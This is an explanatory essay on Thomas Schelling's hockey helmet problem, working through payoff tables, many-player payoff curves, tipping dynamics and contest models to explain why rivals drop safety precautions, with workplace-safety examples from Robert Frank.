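# Schelling's Hockey Helmet Problem and Races That Wear Away Safety Precautions

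## The hockey players who would not wear helmets

Schelling's hockey helmet problem is a puzzle in economics and game theory about why people all go without a protection that they would all prefer everyone to have. Most professional hockey players in the 1960s chose to play without helmets, even though they knew the danger and some said they would not mind a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The usual explanation is that a player gains a small advantage over his opponents by leaving his helmet off, but when they do the same, the advantage disappears and everyone is left unprotected. Economists have applied the same reasoning to workplace safety, and more recently researchers have applied it to companies racing to develop artificial intelligence.

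The problem takes its name from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who used the players as the opening example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Schelling was then at Harvard and known for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence. The paper studies either-or choices in which one person's decision matters to others, such as getting vaccinated, carrying a gun, or keeping to a whaling quota. Decades later, in the interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he told Aaron Steelman that he always looked for something to make a first paragraph interesting, and that he had happened to notice the injured player. The case suited him because everyone in it might wish "to be compelled to do something that they wouldn't do on their own".

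### What Newsweek reported

On 21 September 1969, Ted Green, a defenseman with the Boston Bruins, got into a stick fight with Wayne Maki of the St. Louis Blues during an exhibition game in Ottawa. Maki's stick fractured Green's skull and damaged his brain, and Green missed the whole season. Newsweek explained in its 6 October issue why players still would not wear helmets, and Schelling's paper begins with a passage from that report.

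Newsweek gave several reasons why players went without helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull cited vanity. Many players believed a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from opponents. The magazine expected helmets to spread only through fear of injuries like Green's, or through a rule. One unnamed player said, "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," but he went without "because the other guys don't". He knew this was silly and thought most players felt the same. If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

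Schelling found a remark by Don Awrey, also a Bruins defenseman, more telling. After seeing Green following the blow, Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet, adding "I don't care what anybody says". Schelling noted that viewers of Channel 38 in Boston knew that Awrey did not wear one. Fear was one of the two routes to helmet use that Newsweek had predicted, but it had not changed Awrey's habits, even though he had seen the injury himself.

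Of the motives in the report, only lost efficiency involves a competitive edge, meaning a gain in relative position that a player gets by dropping a precaution while the others keep it. Vanity and ridicule have to do with looks and reputation. Awrey seems to have expected mockery, since he said nothing about playing worse. Later in the paper, Schelling observed that other people may take a voluntary helmet for cowardice, whereas nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that his league requires. A league rule therefore changes what a helmet signals, and players might welcome the rule for that reason even if helmets didn't hurt their play. Schelling then set this complication aside and assumed for the rest of the paper that only the choices themselves matter, however people come to make them.

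Later retellings emphasize the competitive advantage of playing without a helmet. The economist Robert Frank, in a column for the Taipei Times (2005), credits Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* with the account that is now standard: a player without a helmet raises his team's odds of winning, perhaps because he sees and hears a little better or intimidates opponents, but the advantage disappears once everyone does the same. The 1973 paper does not spell this out. A teaching module from Georgia State University, EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, adds overheating to the reasons for going without a helmet and counts ridicule as a competitive disadvantage too, since a player who looks scared intimidates nobody. That is a fair point, because a fearless image may help in a game as rough as hockey. But Newsweek reported only what players believed about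 helmets and performance. Players would go without helmets even if that belief were mistaken, and the easier remedy would then be to correct it.

### Two players and a table

We will assume for now that the edge is real and that the league has only two players, opponents A and B, who each decide whether to wear a helmet. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player overall, including his chances of winning and the risk to his head. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

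| | B helmeted | B bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **A helmeted** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A bareheaded** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B wears a helmet, A gets 3 with a helmet and 4 without. If B plays bareheaded, A gets 1 with a helmet and 2 without. A does better bareheaded in both cases, so going bareheaded is his dominant choice, meaning the one that is best for a party whatever the others do. B faces the same numbers, so both play bareheaded and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had worn helmets.

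The bottom right cell, where neither player wears a helmet, is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only his own choice. If A alone puts on a helmet, his payoff drops from 2 to 1. Both players would be better off if they both wore helmets, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by taking his helmet off.

The result comes from the effect of each player's choice on the other. Schelling called the influence of one person's choice on another's payoff an externality, and its effect on the chooser's own payoff the internality. Going bareheaded gains a player 1 point, whatever his opponent does. It lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 points, from 3 to 1 if he wears a helmet and from 4 to 2 if he does not. This harm is competitive, because one player's bare head reduces the other's chances of winning without raising his risk of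 head injury. Each player considers only his own gain, so both go bareheaded, and each gains 1 point, loses 2 and ends up 1 point worse off than if both had worn helmets.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dropping the precaution is the dominant choice for each party, meaning that it is better whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all drop it than if all keep it. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. In the version McAdams (2008) gives in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each suspect serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years.

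### A second table that fits the same words

EconPort follows the textbook reading and presents the hockey case as a prisoner's dilemma between two teams. Schelling's paper lists helmets among its examples of either-or choices and analyses the prisoner's dilemma and several other games, but it does not identify which game the hockey players are in. That is harder to decide than it looks, because swapping each player's two highest payoffs, the 3 and the 4, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game.

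| | B helmeted | B bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **A helmeted** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A bareheaded** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best outcome for each player is that both wear helmets. A prefers to wear one if B does (4 against 3), but still prefers to play bareheaded if B does (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both wear helmets and one where neither does. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each party keeps the precaution only if it expects the others to. McAdams's example is a bank run, where depositors leave their money in the bank unless they expect others to rush to withdraw theirs.

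The unnamed player said that he went bareheaded because the others did. The right-hand column of each table, where the opponent is bareheaded, describes the league he knew. A's payoffs in that column are the same in both tables, 1 with a helmet and 2 without, so the player had the same reason to leave his helmet off in either game. His "because" may point to the second table, since a man with a dominant choice would go bareheaded whatever the others did, but one word in a magazine quotation is weak evidence. His remark about a rule does not settle the question either, because in both tables the two players do better when both wear helmets than when neither does. Awrey's broken vow also fits both games, since a player who puts on a helmet alone goes from 2 to 1 in each.

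A's payoffs differ between the tables only in the left-hand column, where the opponent wears a helmet. To know which game the players were in, one would have to know what a player does when everyone around him already wears a helmet, which nobody could observe in 1969.

The games differ in the sizes of three quantities, measured relative to the outcome in which both players are bareheaded: *s* is the value of a player's own protection, *g* is the gain from being the only bareheaded player, and *h* is the cost of being the only helmeted one. When his opponent wears a helmet, a player goes bareheaded if *g* is greater than *s*. When his opponent is bareheaded, he goes bareheaded if *h* is greater than *s*. In the first table, *s* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 2, so he goes bareheaded whatever his opponent does. In the second, *s* = 2, *g* = 1 and *h* = 3, so he matches his opponent, because the risk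 of playing bareheaded outweighs the advantage of being the only one without a helmet but not the disadvantage of being the only one with a helmet.

The motives that later retellings dropped matter here. Ridicule falls on a player who is the only one in a helmet, so it raises *h* but not *g* and pushes the case towards the assurance game. A real advantage in vision or hearing raises both. If Newsweek's list was accurate, the players may have been a mixture of some who would keep a helmet on once the others had one and some who would take it off again.

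### Enforcement or confidence

The two games have different remedies. Schelling distinguished between better outcomes that are self-enforcing once people confidently expect them and those that require coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best choice doesn't depend on what A expects B to do. If we treat the payoffs as quantities and A thinks B will wear a helmet with probability *p*, then in the first table wearing a helmet gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and playing bareheaded gives 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Playing bareheaded is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. A promise from B to wear a helmet doesn't help, since even if A believes it, A gets 4 by playing bareheaded and only 3 by wearing a helmet. A penalty works if the league takes more than one point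 from anyone who plays bareheaded, because wearing a helmet then becomes the dominant choice. But players will take their helmets off again if the league stops enforcing the rule.

In the second table a helmet is worth 1 + 3*p* and a bare head 2 + *p*, so A wears the helmet once he thinks it more likely than not that B will. Schelling wrote that it may be enough here for everyone to expect everyone else to make the right choice, and talking may be enough to create that expectation. He also warned, in a point that fits hockey well, that once the worse equilibrium has become the custom, people can stay in it indefinitely, each waiting for enough others to switch. A rule is still useful then because it sets a date for everyone to switch, after which the league hardly needs to enforce it.

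People easily mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams searched a database of law reviews in August 2008 and found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, against 121 for the assurance game or stag hunt. He also found lawyers describing an assurance game but calling it a prisoner's dilemma. In a 1989 opinion, for example, a federal appeals judge wrote that both prisoners would go free if both kept silent, while a lone confessor would serve a year. On those terms, a prisoner who trusts his partner to keep silent should do the same, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams suspects that people are drawn to the prisoner's dilemma partly because the case for a law is unusually strong when there is a single equilibrium and legal sanctions can make everyone better off. Anyone who wants a rule therefore has some reason to see a prisoner's dilemma, so it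 is worth checking whether the payoffs fit one.

### Three conditions

With more than two players the choices also depend on how many others keep their helmets on, but the explanation rests on the same three conditions:

1. Dropping the precaution alone gives an edge.
2. The edge vanishes when all drop it.
3. Each party prefers that all keep the precaution to that all drop it.

All three conditions can hold in both tables. In the second table, a lone bareheaded player can still have an edge, but it is worth less to him than the protection he gives up. The conditions therefore don't determine whether a common rule, one that binds every rival at once, needs permanent enforcement or only has to get everyone to switch together. But the explanation needs all three. If the first fails, players have some other reason for going bareheaded. If the second fails, dropping the precaution brings a lasting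 benefit, such as a faster and better game, which has to be weighed against the injuries. If the third fails, a rule forces on the players something they do not want.

Evidence about the first two conditions comes from performance records before and after a rule took effect, and from experiments in which people race for a prize. Evidence about the third comes from votes, public statements and how rivals respond when someone offers them a common rule.

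## Schelling's payoff curves for many players

A two-by-two table shows only whether one other player wears a helmet. In a whole league, a player's best choice can depend on how many others wear one, so Schelling replaced the table with a pair of curves. He used them again in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, in the chapter that Steelman cites in the Richmond Fed interview as "Hockey Helmets, Daylight Saving, and Other Binary Choices".

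### How to read the curves

For any one player, the horizontal axis shows *x*, the number of other players who wear helmets, from none at the left to all of them at the right. The vertical axis shows the player's own payoff. One curve gives his payoff at each *x* if he plays without a helmet, and the other gives his payoff if he wears one.

A player will make whichever choice has the higher curve at the current *x*, and the vertical gap between the curves is how much he gains by choosing it over the other. The slopes show how the other players' choices affect him. If a curve rises to the right, he is better off when more of them wear helmets. If one curve lies above the other at every *x*, the choice it represents is dominant.

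Schelling's count of helmet wearers leaves out the player himself, so his two possible payoffs can be compared at the same point on the chart. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, instead plotted payoffs against the total number of people who cooperate. On that chart, a player who puts on a helmet moves one step to the right, so his bareheaded payoff with *m* wearers has to be compared with his helmeted payoff with *m* + 1. Dawes warned against assuming that the higher curve always marks the better choice. For example, if the helmeted curve rose by one point per wearer and lay only half a point below the bareheaded one, a player would gain half a point by putting a helmet on.

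Schelling used the curves to extend the prisoner's dilemma from two people to many. His definition has four parts:

1. Everyone faces the same either-or choice with the same payoffs.
2. Everyone has a dominant choice, and it is the same one for all.
3. Whichever choice a person makes, he is better off the more of the others make the dominated choice, meaning the one that is worse for the chooser.
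4. There is some number *k*, greater than 1, such that if *k* or more people make the dominated choice and the rest do not, those who make it are better off than if nobody had. With fewer than *k* this is not true.

*k* is the size of the smallest viable coalition, which is the smallest group whose members gain if they all keep the precaution, even if nobody else does. Schelling used "coalition" loosely, so its members may have signed an enforceable contract, be forced to cooperate, or simply follow the golden rule. People who stay out gain more than the members do. If *k* equals the whole population, an agreement benefits its members only if everybody joins.

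### Twenty-one players

Suppose a league has 21 players, and let *x* be the number of the other 20 who wear helmets. A bareheaded player gets *x* points and a helmeted player gets *x* − 6. The two payoff curves are parallel straight lines, six points apart, so going bareheaded is dominant.

If everyone plays bareheaded, *x* is 0 and each player gets 0. If everyone wears a helmet, each sees 20 helmeted others and gets 14. Now suppose only seven players agree to wear helmets. Each of them sees six others in helmets and gets 6 − 6 = 0, the same as if nobody wore one. The other 14 players see seven helmets and get 7 each. With eight in the group, each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 8. The smallest viable coalition is therefore eight players, and each of them could raise his payoff from 1 to 7 by leaving it.

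A player who goes bareheaded gains 6 points and takes 1 point from each of the 20 others, so the league as a whole loses 14. Dawes proved that parallel lines like these always describe a commons dilemma, in which a person keeps the gain from an action while a larger loss is spread over the group. He also showed that if the private gain and the total damage stay fixed, the temptation increases with the size of the group. In his terms, going bareheaded here gives a player 7 points and does 21 points of damage, but he bears only 1 point of that damage, which leaves him 6 points ahead. If only three players shared the same damage, each would lose 7 points, and a player would gain nothing by going bareheaded.

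The value of *k* can also change with the size of the population. Schelling contrasted two problems that whalers face. Building a lighthouse requires only enough whalers to share the cost, however many others use the light for free. Saving the whales depends on how many whalers stay outside the agreement. Once enough of them hunt without limit, no group can gain by restraining itself. A precaution that puts its user at a competitive disadvantage seems closer to the second case, since each newcomer who skips it can take something from those who keep it.

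A coalition can also grow so large that the remaining players no longer gain from a rule covering everyone. Once 14 of the 21 players wear helmets, each of the other seven gets 14 points bareheaded, the same as he would get if all 21 wore them. With 15 in helmets, the six holdouts get 15 points each and would lose a point under a common rule. They still prefer a fully helmeted league to a bareheaded one, but they like the current mix best. Schelling noted that the coalition's members could still force the rest to join by threatening to disband, although the threat works only if the others believe it. Support for a common rule may therefore depend on when someone proposes it, because players who would welcome it in a bareheaded league may oppose it once most of the others wear helmets.

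### A tipping point

Suppose a helmeted player instead gets 2*x* − 6, while a bareheaded player still gets *x*. Each additional helmet then helps the helmeted more than the bareheaded, as it might if ridicule faded when helmets became common. The table compares the payoffs at several values of *x*.

| Others in helmets (*x*) | Bareheaded | Helmeted, parallel lines (*x* − 6) | Helmeted, crossing lines (2*x* − 6) |
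|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 34 |

When the lines cross, a player does better without a helmet if he sees fewer than six helmets, and better with one if he sees more than six. At *x* = 6, the tipping point, he is indifferent. The league has two equilibria, one where nobody wears a helmet and each player gets 0, and one where all players wear helmets and each gets 34.

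A group of five is viable. Each member sees four other helmets and gets 2, which is more than the 0 he got when everyone was bareheaded. But the group is too small to attract anyone else, since an outsider gets 5 bareheaded and would get only 4 if he joined. The five are also in a small prisoner's dilemma, because any of them could get 4 by taking his helmet off. With seven in the group, an outsider gets 7 bareheaded and 8 with a helmet, so he joins, which gives the remaining outsiders even more reason to join.

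Schelling concluded that the prisoner's dilemma may differ from a game with two equilibria only in the size of the population. If the crossing-lines league shrinks to six players, nobody can see more than five other helmets. Each player is then always better off bareheaded, although each would get 4 points if all six wore helmets and 0 if none did. That is a prisoner's dilemma. With only three players, each would get −2 even if all wore helmets, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement. Schelling called the prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", one without enough people to get past the tipping point. Shrinking the league has this effect only if payoffs depend on the number of players who wear helmets. If they depend on the proportion, the tipping point moves with the population and a smaller league still has one.

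### Other inefficient equilibria

The curves can also cross the other way. Suppose a helmeted player gets 3 + *x*/2, and a bareheaded player still gets *x*. A player now prefers a helmet when fewer than six others wear one and a bare head when more than six do. Neither choice is dominant, and the league settles with six or seven players in helmets. If seven wear them, those seven get 6 points each and the others get 7. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some players protect themselves without any agreement, but everyone would still do better, with 13 points each, if all 21 wore helmets. A few more players could gain by putting on helmets together, but some of the players already in helmets would then take theirs off.

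Schelling therefore thought that people paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma. He saw the general problem as any situation where people who choose separately end up worse off than they could by organizing their choices. As in the two-player games, some of the better outcomes last without enforcement and others need it. Only the league whose payoff lines cross and produce two equilibria keeps its players in helmets without enforcement. The league that settles at six or seven needs enforcement as much as the prisoner's dilemma does.

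The best outcome need not involve everyone. In the parallel-lines league, each additional helmet adds 14 points to the total, so the total is highest when all 21 players wear one. With smallpox vaccination, the benefit to others tapers off before everyone is vaccinated, while each dose still carries a risk. Schelling imagined health officials announcing that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated, and then asked what parents would choose for their own children. The officials would have to decide who goes without and get the others to comply. In some cases the total is highest with fewer than *k* participants, so those who take part end up worse off than if nobody had, unless the others compensate them.

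### Players who differ

So far every player has had the same payoffs. Schelling also considered the case where some people lose more than others by taking the precaution. In one of his illustrations, the 30 percent who lose least can form a viable coalition, and a coalition can grow to include as many as 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent lose so much by joining that even full participation leaves them worse off than if nobody took part. This violates the condition that each party prefers all keeping the precaution to all dropping it, so a rule would help most players but harm a few.

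He also drew a simpler curve for such a population, which he called "Induced Right Choice". It shows what share of people would want to keep the precaution, given the share who currently keep it. Suppose that when 30 percent of players wear helmets, only 20 percent want to. Some will take theirs off, which discourages others, and use falls. If 70 percent want to wear helmets when 50 percent do, use rises. A tipping point lies somewhere between 30 and 50 percent, where the share who want helmets equals the share who wear them. Use may also stop rising before everyone wears a helmet. If 90 percent wear helmets but only 85 percent want to, a few take theirs off, and use settles where the two shares match again.

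The curve of induced choices requires less information than the payoff curves, since each player only has to report how many others would have to wear helmets before he would. But it leaves out how much anyone gains or loses, so it can predict where voluntary use might settle but not whether the players are better off there.

### Visible choices and compulsory helmets

A player can respond to the others' choices only if he can see them. Helmets are easy to see, but Schelling pointed out that many precautions are not. A driver can count the snow tires around him but cannot tell how many passing cars carry a tow chain. Nobody can see who has been vaccinated without asking people to roll up their sleeves. Schelling generally assumed that people could see what others were doing, but he called this a special case and "often an especially easy one to deal with". Visibility also affects enforcement,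 because an enforcer who can observe only the total, and not each person, cannot tell whom to punish.

Schelling used weapons to illustrate the effect of hiding a choice. A person may want to carry a gun if everyone else does but prefer to go unarmed if nobody does, so the payoff lines cross and there are two equilibria. If people conceal their guns, that person can't tell how many others are armed, or therefore which choice is better. Schelling thought it more likely that visibility changes the payoffs themselves, since the risk of carrying a gun depends on whether others can see it. The situation may then become a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons. In the same footnote, he asked whether the reasoning applied to nations with nuclear weapons.

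A rule can also raise the helmeted curve, because wearing a compulsory helmet does not look cowardly. If ridicule made up 2 of the 6 points that a player in the parallel-lines league loses by wearing a helmet, and a rule removed it, everyone would get 16 instead of 14. The league could also keep helmets on with any penalty above 4 points, instead of above 6. The evidence for this effect is only anecdotal. Schelling believed that motorcyclists probably wore their helmets more gladly in states that required them, and he quoted an article about high-school boys who would never rent a tuxedo on their own but liked being forced to wear one.

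### Which curves fit hockey

EconPort describes hockey as a prisoner's dilemma, which corresponds to payoff curves that never cross. Whether the curves cross depends on how the gap between them changes as more players wear helmets. An advantage in vision or hearing might be worth about the same whether or not opponents wear helmets, which would keep the curves roughly parallel. Ridicule probably weakens as helmets become common, which brings the curves closer together at the right of the graph. They cross if a helmet's protection is then worth more to a player than the edge he gives up.

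If the players were a mixture, as Newsweek's list of motives suggests, Schelling's version with differing players fits best. In the simpler league with parallel payoff lines, voluntary helmet use never spreads by itself, however many players have already switched. In the other simple league, where the lines cross, it speeds up once it passes the tipping point and survives if the rule lapses.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the curves instead of assuming them, though no payoff measurements exist for the hockey players of 1969. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes simulations in which computer agents learned to harvest a shared resource and could "tag" rivals. The researchers fixed how many agents followed each of two learned policies, measured the payoffs, and plotted them in "Schelling diagrams". When one more agent gave up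 tagging, the remaining taggers gained and the other non-taggers lost. The slopes therefore had opposite signs, unlike the curves for helmets, which both rise.

Hockey also differs from Schelling's model in having teams. Schelling assumed that only the number of people making each choice matters, and that everyone affects everyone else equally. He showed that grouping people into blocs can change what they choose. If the 21 players in the parallel-lines league split into blocs of 10 and 11, each deciding for all its members, each bloc would choose helmets whatever the other did, because much of the harm from a bare head falls on the bloc's own members. By wearing helmets, the bloc of 10 gets 3 points a player instead of 0 if the other bloc is bareheaded, and 14 instead of 11 if the other is helmeted. In hockey, a player's edge hurts his opponents and helps his teammates, so a team that decides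 as a bloc may have even more reason to go bareheaded than a player who decides alone.

The either-or choice is another simplification. A player might wear a lighter helmet, or a league might ration a dangerous practice without banning it. Schelling described a road-rationing scheme in which people drive three days a week and take the train on the other two. If most of the benefit comes before everyone has joined, a limit of four days might work better than a limit of three. He also showed that adding a third option can move a population from one of the original two to the other. People will adopt a partial precaution without any agreement if it is better than none even for someone who adopts it alone. Enough people may then be using it to make the full precaution worthwhile. If so, everyone ends up switching to the full precaution. A light helmet could have this effect if it took away very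 little of a player's edge.

### How populations adjust and tip

Schelling did not specify how quickly people change their minds or in what order, and he warned that each equilibrium in his diagrams was only a potential one. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter added dynamics in 1978. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does, and followed the process from a point where nobody had acted. He found that a slight change in the mix of thresholds can greatly change how many people end up acting.

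Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, turned Schelling's curves into a process with separate rounds. In each round people see what both choices paid in the previous one, and a fraction of those who made the worse choice switch. If *x* is now the share of people in helmets, and helmets paid more, the next share is

*x* + *a* · *g*(*s* × gap) · (1 − *x*),

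where *a* is the largest fraction that can switch in one round, *s* is the speed of reaction, and *g* is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the difference in payoffs grows. A matching formula covers the rounds in which bare heads paid more. For crossing lines with two equilibria, the result confirms Schelling's analysis. The share moves steadily down to nobody if it starts below the tipping point and up to everybody if it starts above.

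The league that settles with some players in helmets can swing back and forth instead when players react quickly. In one of Bischi and Merlone's examples, the payoff lines cross at 25 percent. Suppose that in every round half of the players who made the worse choice switch, however small the difference in payoffs. If 20 percent wear helmets, wearing one has the higher payoff, so half of the other 80 percent put one on and the share jumps to 60 percent. Going without now has the higher payoff, and the share falls to 30 and then 15 percent before it jumps again. It ends up cycling through about 57, 29 and 14 percent and never settles at 25. Slower reactions, or more frequent chances to revise a choice, dampen the swings.

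Overreaction can destroy a precaution that nearly everyone has adopted. In Schelling's insecticide example, the payoff curves cross twice because spraying is pointless if no neighbor sprays, worthwhile if a moderate number do, and unnecessary if nearly all do. In one of Bischi and Merlone's simulations, a population that starts with 90 percent spraying settles at a high level of spraying, while one that starts with 98 percent ends with nobody spraying. In the second case, so many people stop at once that the share spraying drops below the lower crossing point and cannot recover. Helmet use in hockey is less likely to collapse this way, because a player's head is no safer when his opponents wear helmets.

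In *Social Reinforcement*, the economists Heal and Kunreuther (2007) define a tipping set as a group whose switch leads everyone else to switch. They proved that a tipping set need not include nearly everyone if the population is large enough and each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the rest by at least some minimum amount. The set has to be larger if a person loses more by switching alone, but it can be smaller if each switch helps the next one more. In the crossing-lines league, a lone wearer loses 6 points and each additional helmet reduces the loss by 1, so seven players are enough. The theorem does not apply to the parallel-lines league, where the last bareheaded player still gains 6 points by not wearing a helmet.

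If people differ in how strongly they influence others, the smallest tipping set consists of the most influential. A regulator then has to persuade or subsidize only those few. Heal and Kunreuther mention airbags, which Mercedes-Benz first installed in a few models at very high cost. As more manufacturers made them standard, mass production lowered the price for the rest. A hockey player who puts on a helmet, by contrast, can make helmets look less odd, but he does not restore the advantage the next player loses by wearing one.

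A small tipping set can also be fragile. The published version, Heal and Kunreuther (2010), gives an example with ten people. Each person who keeps the precaution gets one point for every other person who keeps it. Without it, person 1 gets 0.91 points, person 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for person 10. If everyone has dropped it and person 10 takes it up, person 1 follows, then person 2, until all ten have it. The paper counts this as an equilibrium, but person 10 now gets 9 points and would get 9.1 by dropping the precaution again. If he does, person 9 drops it too, then person 8, and so on until no one has it. The other nine keep the precaution only as long as something outside the game, such as a subsidy or a penalty, holds person 10 to it.

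Players who never change their choice can also change what the rest of a population does. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) adds committed cooperators and committed defectors to several games. In a game with two equilibria, the worse one disappears once there are more committed cooperators than the tipping point requires. Committed defectors can eliminate the better one if the remaining players are too few to reach the tipping point even when they all cooperate. In the crossing-lines league, 15 players who always refused helmets would be enough. At most six players could then wear helmets, and each of them would see no more than five others wearing one, so he would do better to take his off.

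## Why an edge vanishes when every rival takes it

Schelling drew his curves on the assumption that each player who goes without a helmet makes the other players worse off. When rivals compete for rank, this harm follows from the competition itself. Only one side can win, so any increase in one rival's chance of winning reduces the others' combined chance by the same amount.

### A contest for one prize

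Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is his speed divided by the sum of both speeds. A rival who keeps the precaution has a speed of 1. Dropping it raises his speed to 1.5 but exposes him to an expected harm of 6. This is a private risk, meaning the harm falls only on the rival who dropped the precaution. If the harm fell on every rival, the calculation would change.

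If both keep the precaution, each wins half the time and gets 50 on average. If only A drops it, he wins with probability 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, so he gets 60 − 6 = 54 and B gets 40. If both drop it, each has a speed of 1.5 out of a total of 3, so each again wins half the time and gets 50 − 6 = 44.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 50, 50 | 40, 54 |
| **A drops** | 54, 40 | 44, 44 |

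Each rival gains 4 points by dropping the precaution, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The first to drop it takes 10 points of expected prize from the other, who takes them back by dropping it too. Both are now 50% faster than before, but only relative speed affects the odds of winning, so neither has gained any expected prize and both suffer the harm.

With two equal rivals, one's gain is the other's loss, so the gain from being the only one to drop the precaution always equals the loss from being the only one to keep it. Competition for the prize therefore cannot by itself produce an assurance game between them. An assurance game requires an added penalty that falls only on the lone helmet wearer, such as ridicule.

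With more rivals, the edge from dropping a precaution can shrink as others drop it too. If five rivals compete for the same prize of 100, the first to drop the precaution raises his chance of winning from 20 to about 27 percent, a gain worth more than the harm of 6. Once four have dropped it, the fifth would gain only 5.7 points by following, so he keeps it. The four then get about 15.4 each after the harm, and the fifth gets 14.3. If all five had kept the precaution, each would have had 20. With ten rivals, the first would gain only 4.3 points, so nobody drops the precaution. The gain shrinks because each rival's expected share of the prize is smaller. If the prize grew with the field, so that each rival still expected 50 at the start, the gain from being the only one to drop the precaution would rise from 10 points with two rivals to about 18 with five.

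### When the speed is worth the risk

So far speed has been useful only for beating the other rival. Now suppose it also brings a benefit *b* to anyone who speeds up, even if his rival speeds up just as much. A company that skips a test, for example, may save money as well as time. Call the private harm from dropping the precaution *c*. In the two-rival contest, a rival who drops the precaution alone gets 60 + *b* − *c*, and if both drop it, each gets 50 + *b* − *c*.

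Dropping it pays against a rival who keeps it if 60 + *b* − *c* is more than 50, and against a rival who drops it if 50 + *b* − *c* is more than 40. Both reduce to *c* < *b* + 10. The two are worse off together if 50 + *b* − *c* is less than 50, which means *c* > *b*. There is a trap only when both hold:

*b* < *c* < *b* + 10.

The table shows the three possible results when *b* is 2.

| Harm *c* | Both keep | Lone dropper | Lone keeper | Both drop | Result |
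|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 61 | 40 | 51 | Both drop it and gain 1 each |
| 6 | 50 | 56 | 40 | 46 | Both drop it and lose 4 each |
| 13 | 50 | 49 | 40 | 39 | Both keep it |

In the first row, the speed is worth its risk, and a rule enforcing the precaution would leave each rival a point worse off. In the last row, the risk deters both rivals without a rule. Only the middle row describes a wasteful race. The edge is the same in all three rows, so seeing rivals cut precautions to get ahead is not enough to show that a race is wasteful. One also has to compare the harm with the benefit that remains when everyone is fast.

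The 10 in the condition is the edge, which depends on the prize. If the prize is *V* and dropping the precaution multiplies speed by *r*, the edge is *V*(*r* − 1)/(2(*r* + 1)). A prize of 50 gives an edge of 5, so neither rival would accept a harm of 6 to gain it. A prize of 1,000 gives an edge of 100, and both rivals would accept a harm of 99 even if speed had no other benefit.

### Frank's positional arms races

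Robert Frank, whose newspaper column retold the helmet story, argues in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) and *The Darwin Economy* (2011) that such races account for much of what people buy and many of the risks they take. In the later book, he compares the hockey players to bulls that compete for mates by size. No bull can escape the competition alone, because one that weighed much less than the others would never mate.

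Frank calls a good positional if its value depends on how it compares with what others have. When one person's purchase changes that comparison for everyone else, he calls the effect a positional externality. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of a job applicant who buys an expensive suit. The other applicants look worse beside him, so they buy better suits too. Each then has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money.

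Most goods are positional to some degree, but Frank's argument depends on some being more positional than others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house. But most also choose four weeks of vacation where others get six over two weeks where others get one. People who compete over houses but not vacations will spend too much on houses and work too much to pay for them.

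If consumption and weapons were equally positional, there would be no arms race. A country that cared as much about falling behind its rival in consumption as in weapons would gain nothing by moving money from one to the other. The same reasoning applies to precautions. A hockey player gives up safety to improve his standing because the league ranks teams by games won, not by how safely they play.

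### Safety rules as agreements among workers

Frank applies the idea mainly to workplace safety. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, Frank and Sunstein (2001) imagine two workers, Smith and Jones, who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week, values earning more than the other at an extra $100, and counts earning less as a $100 loss.

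If both workers take safe jobs, each gets the equivalent of $400. If both take risky jobs, each gets $350. A worker who takes the risky job alone gets $450 and leaves the other with $300, so both take risky jobs. This is the same trap as in the contest, with different numbers. The extra pay is the benefit *b* of $50, the lost safety is the harm *c* of $100, and the edge over the other worker is worth $100. The harm is more than the extra pay alone ($50) but less than the extra pay plus the edge ($150). On this view, a safety rule is an agreement among workers not to compete by giving up safety for pay.

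Workers need not be envious for this to happen. In Frank (2024), *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist*, parents take riskier jobs because the extra pay helps them afford a house near a better school, much as hockey players go without helmets to gain speed. When all parents do this, they bid up the prices of those houses, and half the children still attend schools in the bottom half.

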